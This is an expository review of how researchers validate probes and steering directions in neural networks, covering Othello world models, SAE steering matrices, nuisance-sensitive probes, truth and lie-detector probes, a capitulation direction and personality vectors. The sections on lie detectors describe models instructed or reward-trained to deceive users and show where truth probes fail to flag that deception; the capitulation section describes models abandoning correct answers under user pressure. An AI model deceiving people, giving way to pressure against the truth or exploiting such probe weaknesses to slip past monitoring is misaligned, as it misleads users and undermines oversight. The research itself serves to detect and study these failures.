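Nanda et al. also warned against "projecting our preconceptions", and the labels "mine" and "yours" may not be the only useful ones. They found a direction for discs that had just been flipped, which someone using only those two labels would have had no reason to look for. Subtracting this direction from the model's activations reduced the average number of errors, measured against a board without the flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

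### Who placed the disc, and whose is it now?

A probe might also do well by reading who originally placed each disc, without information about later flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well this could work by training classifiers on each square's history, including which player had placed a disc there and how long ago. The classifiers had no access to the network and never calculated a flip.

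The classifiers scored 80 per cent when labelling squares as black, white or empty, while a linear probe of the network scored only 74 per cent. The probe's accuracy on these labels is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and empty, the classifiers scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. The probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the classifiers and perfect accuracy, so this comparison does not undermine the claim that the network represents the current board.

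Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 89 per cent and recovered only 45 per cent of the gap. This is weak evidence against the original result, because Garg trained the probe on fewer positions. Li and colleagues' probe scored 98.3 per cent, and would have recovered more than 90 per cent of the gap if the two accuracies are comparable.

### When does the network use the board?

Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although linear probes were close to their most accurate there. They also trained a one-layer network and found that its activations contained the board but its predictions did not respond properly to edits. The claim that the network uses the board therefore holds for the middle layers of deeper networks, and probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this limit.

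Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for the end of the game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The representation therefore still affects the output, but the network can make some predictions before the representation is complete.

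In 2024, researchers who traced the calculations through individual neurons proposed that the network computes the board state from many local rules. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4, with discs already on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The neuron does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

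The researchers also found 610 neurons that each respond to patterns making one particular move legal. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by 1.5 per cent on average, compared with a change of 0.03 per cent for other moves. The effect is small but specific to the move in question. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more general procedure.

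This proposal challenges the idea that the network learned the rules of Othello as a short, general algorithm, but not the claim that the network represents and uses the board. An edit tests what the network does with the board, regardless of how it calculated the board.

The training games also matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on random Othello games passed tests of coherence, such as whether it predicts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same board, while a network trained on championship games failed them. But the result does not depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar features of the board.

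### Editing without a probe

If the probe finds the wrong direction, an edit based on it may fail even though the network uses the board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, therefore compared two probe-based edits with one based on an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activations from the board. For the inverse-map edit, they replaced one layer's activations with the map's prediction for the new board.

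They trained networks on ordinary Othello and on three games with simpler rules. In two of those three, a player could place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and in two of them discs never changed colour. The probe scores below run from 0 for guessing each square's most common state to 1 for perfect accuracy. The edit scores run from −1, where the output matches the original board, to +1, where it matches the edited board.

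| Game | Linear probe | Edit with linear probe | Edit with nonlinear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Simpler placement, with flips | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All three edits worked for ordinary Othello, so the original claim that the model uses its board representation also holds in a test that does not steer along a probe's direction. The inverse map isn't fully independent of the probes, since it is trained on the same kind of paired boards and activations.

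In the second game, only the inverse map succeeded, so someone who had tried only the probe-based edits might have concluded that the network did not use the board. Even three failures can mislead, as in the third game, where the inverse map reached 0.86 when Brodjian and colleagues trained it on positions from a single point in the game instead of all of them. In the fourth game, each square always receives the same colour, so the network never needs to represent colour separately from position. A probe can read the board perfectly there even from a network with random weights.

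An edit can also succeed without showing exactly which board a direction represents. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Linear probes trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

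But the two representations were not identical. In the last layer, the difference between the two games' directions for a square closely followed how often the games disagreed about that square (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Chawla and colleagues caution that similar behaviour where the games agree reveals little about how the network handles the rare cases where they conflict. A test on ordinary positions could therefore support either game's board, just as edits at a single move had supported both the "black" and "mine" interpretations.

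## Known concepts in controlled text: reading a concept and changing it

The Othello studies examined only one trait, the state of the board. A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs several traits, so researchers have to know the values of several concepts for every input. They can use well-documented facts or control the text themselves.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other familiar things to look for directions in a language model that represent a particular attribute, such as a city's continent. Suppose Llama 2 7B completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If the directions are right, replacing the values along them with those from a prompt about Tokyo should change the answer to "Asia" but leave other attributes alone, so the model should still complete "People in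 Paris speak" with "French".

Each method received a score for each requirement. The cause score is the share of replacements that give the target attribute its new value, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. On entities outside the training set, replacing all the activations at once scored 40.5 per cent, SAE features scored 48.6 per cent, and the best method scored 60.1 per cent. The best method had an advantage because its training rewarded both cause and isolation.

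A related method, trained only to change the intended attribute, found directions for the continent that also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. This may reflect how the network stores these facts, but it could also be because the methods trained on the same cities and prompts. It is also unclear whether a network should keep country and language separate, since someone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would probably change their mind about the language spoken there too.

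### What the correlations suggest

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing concepts that can vary freely. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known values for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They ran 382,459 of these sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. In some versions of the training data, they made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often than chance.

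They began with scores based on correlation. The mean correlation coefficient takes the feature whose activation correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. Other scores come from classifiers that predict each concept from all the features. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a feature's usefulness that go to each of the four concepts, then:

disentanglement = 1 + sum of p × log p

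With logarithms to base 4, a feature that helps predict only one concept scores 1. A feature equally useful for two concepts scores 1 + 2 × (0.5 × −0.5), or 0.5, and one equally useful for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept instead of a feature, so it is low when a concept is spread over many features.

The SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most features predicted only one concept, but predicting a concept as well as the SAE allowed generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change the concept it predicted but would rarely change other concepts.

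High disentanglement may be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on artificial representations whose structure they had chosen. When there were more features than concepts, as in an SAE, features that mixed several concepts could score too high on disentanglement. The mean correlation coefficient could approach 1 for mixed features if the concepts were strongly correlated. The paper shares three authors with the study by Mueller and colleagues.

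### The steering matrix

To test their expectation, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set each of these features to five times its maximum activation. They then used probes on the network's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the value is present to the probability that it is not.) In the resulting matrix of changes, each row is a steered feature and each column is a concept value.

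This is close to the comparison missing for nouns and verbs in BERT. The diagonal entries test whether a feature that one method links to a concept also affects that concept when measured by another method. The off-diagonal entries test whether the feature affects other concepts.

Let S(i, j) be the change in concept value j when the researchers steer the feature for concept value i. The two summary scores are:

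selectivity of feature i = |S(i, i)| / sum of |S(i, j)|

independence of concept i = |S(i, i)| / sum of |S(j, i)|

Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, since shifting a sentence toward the past tense should make it less present-tense. Selectivity measures whether a feature changes only its own concept, much as it did for Canby and colleagues, and independence measures whether only that feature changes the concept. The paper's text describes both scores as shares of a whole row or column, but its formulas leave the target out of the sum, so the scores can exceed 1.

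Here is an invented example with one value from each of three concepts:

| Feature steered | Past tense | Passive voice | Positive sentiment | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | **4.0** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Passive voice | 1.0 | **3.0** | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.0 | 1.0 | **2.0** | 0.5 |
| Independence | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | |

The selectivity of the positive feature is 2 / (3 + 1), or 0.5, because it changes tense more than sentiment. The independence of positive sentiment is 2 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 1.0. Someone who looked only at the sentiment column would see that the positive feature has the largest effect there, and might miss its larger effect on tense.

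The real matrices had the expected large values on the diagonal, but steering also changed many unrelated concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of SAE. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
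| Fixed number of active features (Top-K) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A sentiment feature has eight columns for values of other concepts. If its selectivity is 0.25, its average effect on those values is half its effect on the target. If its selectivity is 0.84, the average side effect is about 15 per cent of the target effect. Selectivity also depends on how many concepts the researchers measure, because each new column can only add to the sum of side effects. A feature that scores 0.84 with four concepts might score much lower with forty.

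The most selective feature in each condition scored above these averages, between 0.36 and 1.29, so the methods found at least a few features that mostly changed what they should. Steering at five times the maximum may also have made the results worse.

Mueller and colleagues next asked whether the side effects came from features interfering with one another. They steered two features separately, added the effects, and compared the total with the effect of steering both at once. The total predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for the two concept values they report. In the invented matrix, this would mean that steering the past and positive features together raised the log-odds of past tense by 4 + 3, or 7, with the 3 coming from the positive feature. The effects of two features can therefore add even when each feature affects the other's concept. The team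 concluded that researchers can't establish that two mechanisms have separate roles by showing that their components don't interact.

### Input features and output features

One possible explanation is that the team steered the wrong features. They chose features that correlated with concepts in the input, and a good detector may be a poor control. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already separated these roles in SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get the 20 tokens it most directly promotes, and used this list in two scores:

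- The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list.
- The output score measures how much probability the best-placed token on the list gains when the researchers amplify the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". A correction for the token's rank makes little difference if it is near the top.

One feature in layer 8 activated on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

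Input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones. Few features scored well on both, but the definitions make this likely because the next word in ordinary text usually differs from the current one. A feature that activated on "New" and promoted "York" would have a clear input and a clear output, but its list would contain "York" rather than "New", so its input score would be zero. A feature can therefore have a low input score and still detect something.

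The output score is more useful in practice. Steering produced about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list per text without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. On an existing steering benchmark, selection nearly doubled the score at one layer, from 0.293 to 0.546, but raised it only from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The 0.293 comes from Arad and colleagues' own replication without selection. Compared with the lower published result for SAEs, 0.546 is nearly a threefold gain.

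If steering input features caused the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues found, choosing features by their effects should have raised it. When they chose features by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes, the effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Features with a large effect on their target concept tended to have large effects on other concepts too.

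### A perfect score for the wrong mixture

The steering matrix describes a feature's effect on the output. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) instead examines what in the input affects a probe's score. Klein calls an attribute a nuisance if it is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. In restaurant reviews, for example, the target might be the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance their opinion of the food.

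A short proof shows why accuracy can't separate the two. Let T be 1 if the writer liked the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. One score is simply T. Another is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the scores are:

| Service | Food | T | T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.8 |

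Every review with good service has a mixed score of at least 1, and every review with bad service has one of at most 0.8, so both scores rank all the good-service reviews above all the others. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and it equals 1 for both scores. But if the food gets worse and the service stays the same, only the mixed score falls.

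The proof also exposes a weakness in the steering experiment, which used probes to measure the effects of steering. Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. A probe that computed T + 0.8N with a threshold of 0.9 would pass this check. It would classify service perfectly, and if the two opinions were unrelated in the test data, it would be right about food exactly half the time. But its score would still change whenever the opinion of the food changed. Some of the side effects in the steering matrix could therefore come from the probes rather than the features. Training the probes on sentences with uncorrelated concepts, as the team did, makes this less likely for ordinary text, but it helps less with activations that steering has pushed far outside their usual range.

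### Editing only the nuisance

Klein changes the nuisance in the text (the food opinion), leaves the target (the service opinion) alone, and measures how far the score moves. Klein then divides the average movement by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A result of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that changing the food opinion moves the score as much as changing the service opinion would.

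For the restaurant reviews, people had already written versions that changed only one opinion. A language model wrote the edits for three other settings:

- surgeons and nurses, with gender as the nuisance
- negative product reviews, with negation ("not", "never") as the nuisance
- negative product reviews, with first-person words ("I", "my") as the nuisance

Two language models then judged each pair of texts without knowing which one had been edited or what should have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found no change in the target and no other major change in meaning. Klein used word lists to confirm that the nuisance had changed in the product reviews, and used the judges to confirm it elsewhere. This left 86 of the 210 restaurant pairs. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, barely moved the scores, so the probes were not simply reacting to any change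 in wording, although the placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites of restaurant reviews.

All the probes were linear. For each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary ones on Qwen2.5-7B and another 70 on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer and the training method. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of the training examples. Nine of the service probes on Qwen were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Changing only the food opinion moved their scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. On Gemma, the range was 0.25 to 0.63. Nearly all the occupation probes on Qwen were equally accurate, with an AUROC of up to 0.998, but changing the subject's gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42.

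Klein also edited the service opinion, and every service probe near the top for accuracy responded by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap, about as much as it should. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these probes pass the test of convergent validity, but many fail the test of discriminant validity. Accuracy didn't reliably identify the ones that failed, since its rank correlation with sensitivity to the nuisance among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

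### The training data and the choice of probe

Much of this sensitivity comes from the probe's training data. When Klein made the target and nuisance uncorrelated in training, the average shift in the three other settings fell to within 0.08 of zero. For the restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 on Qwen. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel in an average. The median service probe had an average shift of 0.07, while a typical food edit still moved the score up or down by 0.25. This may be partly because the directions for service and food are similar in these models, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83.

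The product reviews allow a neater comparison because the same kind of text has two nuisances. Negation appears in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. With the same artificial correlation in the training data, probes for negative sentiment picked up first-person words more than negation, with typical shifts of 0.12 to 0.17 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. A nuisance can therefore affect a probe without any natural connection to the target.

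Researchers often can't remove every correlation from their training data, so Klein also looked for better ways to choose a probe. Researchers usually choose the probe with the highest accuracy on development data. An alternative is to choose the probe that does best on conflicting cases, such as good service with bad food. Klein also trained probes after removing the directions along which average activations differed between values of the nuisance. The table shows how much the nuisance changes the chosen probe's score on Qwen.

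| Target and nuisance | Most accurate | Best on conflicting cases | Best on conflicting cases, with removal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Choosing by conflicting cases reduced accuracy only slightly. Across both models, AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 when removal was allowed. The larger drawback is that someone has to think of the nuisance and label it. Klein warns that performance on conflicting cases is not a measure of validity, because a score that reversed the food opinion would rank those cases perfectly. Even the best choice for service moved a third of the way towards the other class when only the food changed.

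In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five ways of finding the directions for a concept in text and speech models. They similarly found that the choice of method affected both how fully those directions contained the concept and how well they isolated it from others. In one speech model, information about speech sounds fitted into a small set of directions, but information about the speaker did not.

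### Reading and changing can favour different directions

A probe that passed all of Klein's tests might still be a poor guide to steering. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that positive reviews have averages 2 higher on the first neuron and 1 higher on the second. The averages differ along (2, 1), which points mainly towards the first neuron. But suppose the first neuron also varies a lot among reviews of the same kind, with a variance of 4, while the second has a variance of only 0.5. If the neurons vary independently within each class, a standard formula for the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance:

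(2/4, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2)

The probe relies mainly on the second neuron because it is less noisy. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore mostly change that neuron, even though real positive and negative reviews differ more on the first neuron.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes for sentiment and truthfulness in three models. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that a direction could not score better just by being more disruptive. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in averages than those that worked best for probing. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related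 gap for a truth probe. The SAE features it weighted most heavily overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that most influenced the output.

The same direction could therefore pass Klein's test but fail in the steering matrix, or the reverse. A direction might respond only to service in the text but change the tone of everything the model writes. Another might respond to both service and food but change only what the model writes about service.

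Nobody has yet applied both tests to the same components. Klein did not steer, and Mueller and colleagues did not measure how features respond when one concept changes in an otherwise identical sentence. Researchers could use Mueller and colleagues' grammar to change only the tense of a sentence and record the response of every feature, then steer those features and record the effect on every concept. Instead of relying on a probe to measure the effect of steering, they could have the model write text and count the past-tense verbs. The experiment would also need more than four concepts, models larger than 9 billion parameters, and nuisances that the researchers had some reason to worry about.

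## Directions for truth, capitulation and personality in language models

Truth, capitulation (giving way to a user's pressure) and personality are harder to define than grammatical properties such as past tense, so researchers have to decide what the trait is before they can ask whether a direction represents it. For example, if a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, it might be lying, or it might be reporting its character's beliefs. Two methods that share a doubtful definition can agree without establishing that a direction represents the trait.

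### Truth and the expected answer

Researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors. A probe trained on honest answers sometimes scores below chance when the model deceives. This suggests that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that there may be a simpler explanation.

In Jayabahu's experiments, the prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. The table shows the true answer and the required answer.

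| User | Flag is 0 | Flag is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | True answer 0, expected answer 0 | True answer 1, expected answer 1 |
| Rival | True answer 0, expected answer 1 | True answer 1, expected answer 0 |

In the top row, the two labels always match, as "black" and "mine" do when black is about to move in Othello. Training a probe for truth on ally trials is therefore the same calculation as training one for the expected answer, and adding more ally trials cannot separate the two. Rival trials can separate them because their labels are always opposite. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer.

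Jayabahu obtained almost exactly this result. Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards, gave rivals a false answer on every test trial. At its final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

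Not every probe trained on ally trials follows the expected answer. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under the same instructions. Both were perfect on ally trials, so comparing them only on those trials would have shown perfect agreement. On rival trials, one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

The probe that scored 1.000 might be reading a copy of the flag's value from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. On these trials, a probe trained on both versions stayed at chance through layer 16 of a Gemma model before rising to 1.000, although it could read a stated value by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably in the harder version.

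The direction derived from both ally and rival trials was the better truth probe, but it was worse for steering. At one layer of a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, steering along it moved the share of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 per cent when the true value was 1. Steering along the direction derived from ally trials alone moved the share between 16 and 93 per cent. Even this larger effect may have nothing to do with truth, because applying the same steering on every trial could simply make the model favour the answer "1".

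### What earlier lie detectors track

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception, which differed mainly in their training data. Three models answered factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

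Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could do this by recognising the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- Likelihood. Examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one.
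- A character's belief. The prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier approaches and for a new probe that the team designed.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
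|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
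| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earlier probes look similar in the first column, but their scores in the other columns suggest that they track different mixtures of properties. The probe based on "Did you lie?" was trained on conversations in which the system prompt demanded honesty or deception, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The score of the probe trained on two replies to the same prompt barely changed. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

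A probe that scores near zero can still depend on truth. Suppose its output is truth plus twice compliance, and only the false answer is compliant. The true answer then gets 1 and the false one gets 2, so the probe always ranks them the wrong way round. Compliance can also affect the output of a probe with a perfect score. With Klein's mixture of the target plus 0.8 times the nuisance, the true answer gets 1 and the false one gets 0.8. To measure the influence of compliance, researchers would have to change it alone, for example by comparing "(13)" with "[13]".

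The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, which serve the same purpose as Jayabahu's rival trials. Its success on the compliance test is therefore expected, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.98 when both answers followed the character's prompt is more impressive, because it had not trained on any characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

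These results also depend on what counts as a lie. The team defined it as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant, so the flat-earther counts as lying. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone interested in deceptive intent might not count a character's sincere statement as a lie, and some of the probes' failures would then be correct readings.

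The team kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so truth and the assistant's belief match on every question, just as truth and the expected answer match for allies. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate truth from the assistant's belief.

### Three ablations of a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to their answers. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study used four types of objection, with five wordings of each: simple doubt, appeals to an authority, expressions of distress, and reports of what other people thought.

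A flip was counted when a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and withdrawn answers were counted separately. In Qwen 1.5B, emotional objections caused fewer flips than simple ones, with an odds ratio of 0.41. Including withdrawn answers changed the ratio to 1.47, although that difference was not statistically significant.

They calculated a direction for capitulation by taking the average activations before the model flipped its answer and subtracting the average before it kept its answer. They calculated this difference within each question, so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones, and tested the direction on held-out questions. To pass, it needed an AUROC of at least 0.70, a minimum set before data collection, and had to beat directions calculated from shuffled labels. It passed only in the three largest models. A direction for whether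 the user had objected at all had an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, so the procedure could find a direction when there was an obvious one.

They then ablated the capitulation direction at every layer in three models and measured flips on new questions.

| Model | Probe score | Change in flips, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
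| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B, flips fell from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, so about three quarters remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction affects behaviour. Three ablations are far too few to show this. If exactly one worked for an unrelated reason, it would have a one in three chance of being the one with the highest probe score. The estimated effects also don't rise steadily with the scores, since the lowest-scoring direction reduced flips more than the middle one.

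The result for Qwen 1.5B is also compatible with a reduction of 4.8 points, so its ablation may have worked just as well. The interval for Llama 8B excludes a reduction that large, but the software used for the ablations made the model repeat itself in 13 per cent of responses, with or without the ablation. Qwen 14B, which scored 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed its ablation because of cost.

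Their control for general disruption was the weak direction in Qwen 1.5B, a smaller model. Ablating random directions in Qwen 7B would have been a better control. They also do not report whether the ablation made Qwen 7B less likely to correct a wrong answer. This is the obvious discriminant test, because ablating a direction for changing one's mind would also reduce flips. Without the ablation, Qwen 7B corrected about 19 per cent of its wrong answers after an objection, so a drop could have been measured.

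The researchers did examine another rival explanation, that the direction tracked the wording of the objections. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so any flip and non-flip on the same question followed different kinds. When the researchers calculated a separate direction for each kind, all the directions pointed at least slightly the same way, which is evidence that wording doesn't explain everything.

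### A steering matrix for personality

In Mueller and colleagues' grammar, the concepts could vary independently, so steering one should ideally have left the others unchanged. Personality traits are correlated in people, so a good steering matrix should have side effects that match those correlations. If students who report more negative feelings also report more loneliness, steering a model towards negative feelings should also make it report more loneliness.

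Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires, with 16 subscales covering traits such as empathy, extraversion and loneliness. They put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had a model predict the student's answers to the others. Larger models reproduced the correlations between the students' traits but exaggerated them.

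For Llama 8B Instruct, the researchers also found a direction for each subscale by predicting the students' scores from the model's activations. They steered along each direction and measured the change in the answers on every subscale, which gave a 16-by-16 matrix. Because some directions might shift all the answers, they subtracted row and column averages and compared the remaining pattern with the correlations among the students' scores. The match was weak but statistically significant (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). Another run with nine directions found by a different method gave a nonsignificant r = 0.14 (p = 0.216).

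The second run compared only 36 pairs of traits, down from 120 in the first, so it had less power and isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. But it may have been the fairer test, because in the first run the directions came from the same students' scores as the correlations. If two traits are correlated among the students, regression will tend to give them similar directions, and steering along similar directions will tend to have similar effects. The method itself could therefore have produced some of the match. The second run avoids this problem because the researchers made up profiles with one trait very high or very low and random answers on everything else.

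The comparison resembles Campbell and Fiske's criterion about patterns of correlations, but it omits the diagonal of the matrix. Hsu and colleagues don't report whether each direction changed its own subscale more than the others, so the steering results can't show that the loneliness direction is mainly about loneliness.

They also do not claim mediation, which would mean that the student's answers in the prompt influence the model's predictions through these directions. Steering shows only that the directions can change the model's predictions. To test mediation, the researchers could have ablated a direction during the original task and checked whether the predictions got worse.

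The task may not depend on directions arranged like human traits. The version of Qwen 14B without instruction training reproduced and exaggerated the students' correlations in its answers, even though the similarities between its directions hardly matched those correlations (r = 0.13, compared with 0.66 after instruction training). Even if the directions did mediate the predictions, they might represent the personality of the person in the prompt, not the model's own.

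### Over a thousand concepts, read and steered

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) validated concept vectors on a much larger scale. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. The vector for a pair was the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories.

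To test whether the vectors could detect their concepts, the team searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for text that scored highly on each vector. gpt-oss-120b then judged whether the highlighted words expressed the intended concept. In each of three model families, the search found at least one confirmed example for every vector, and at least 64 for about 90 per cent of them. To test steering, the team added each vector to a model's activations while it answered neutral prompts. gpt-oss-120b scored the responses from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant and being fluent. At the best settings, the average combined score was between 1.18 and 1.27.

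These tests provide evidence of convergence for many concepts, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. Both tests used the same judge and the same description of each concept, so a single misunderstanding could have affected both.

In both tests, the judge scored only the target concept. A vector for compassion could pass both even if it mostly represented kindness or a generally positive tone, since compassionate text is usually also kind and positive. One published response steered towards calm begins "I'm excited to share", which sounds more enthusiastic than calm. Asking the judge to choose between compassion, kindness and optimism would have been a harder test.

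The stories controlled for some rival explanations. Each pair shared a setting and characters, so those were unlikely to affect the vector. The team chose explicit opposites partly because comparing calm with a mixture of mostly negative emotions might produce a vector for positive feeling in general. Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge that a high reading may still come from a nearby or correlated direction.

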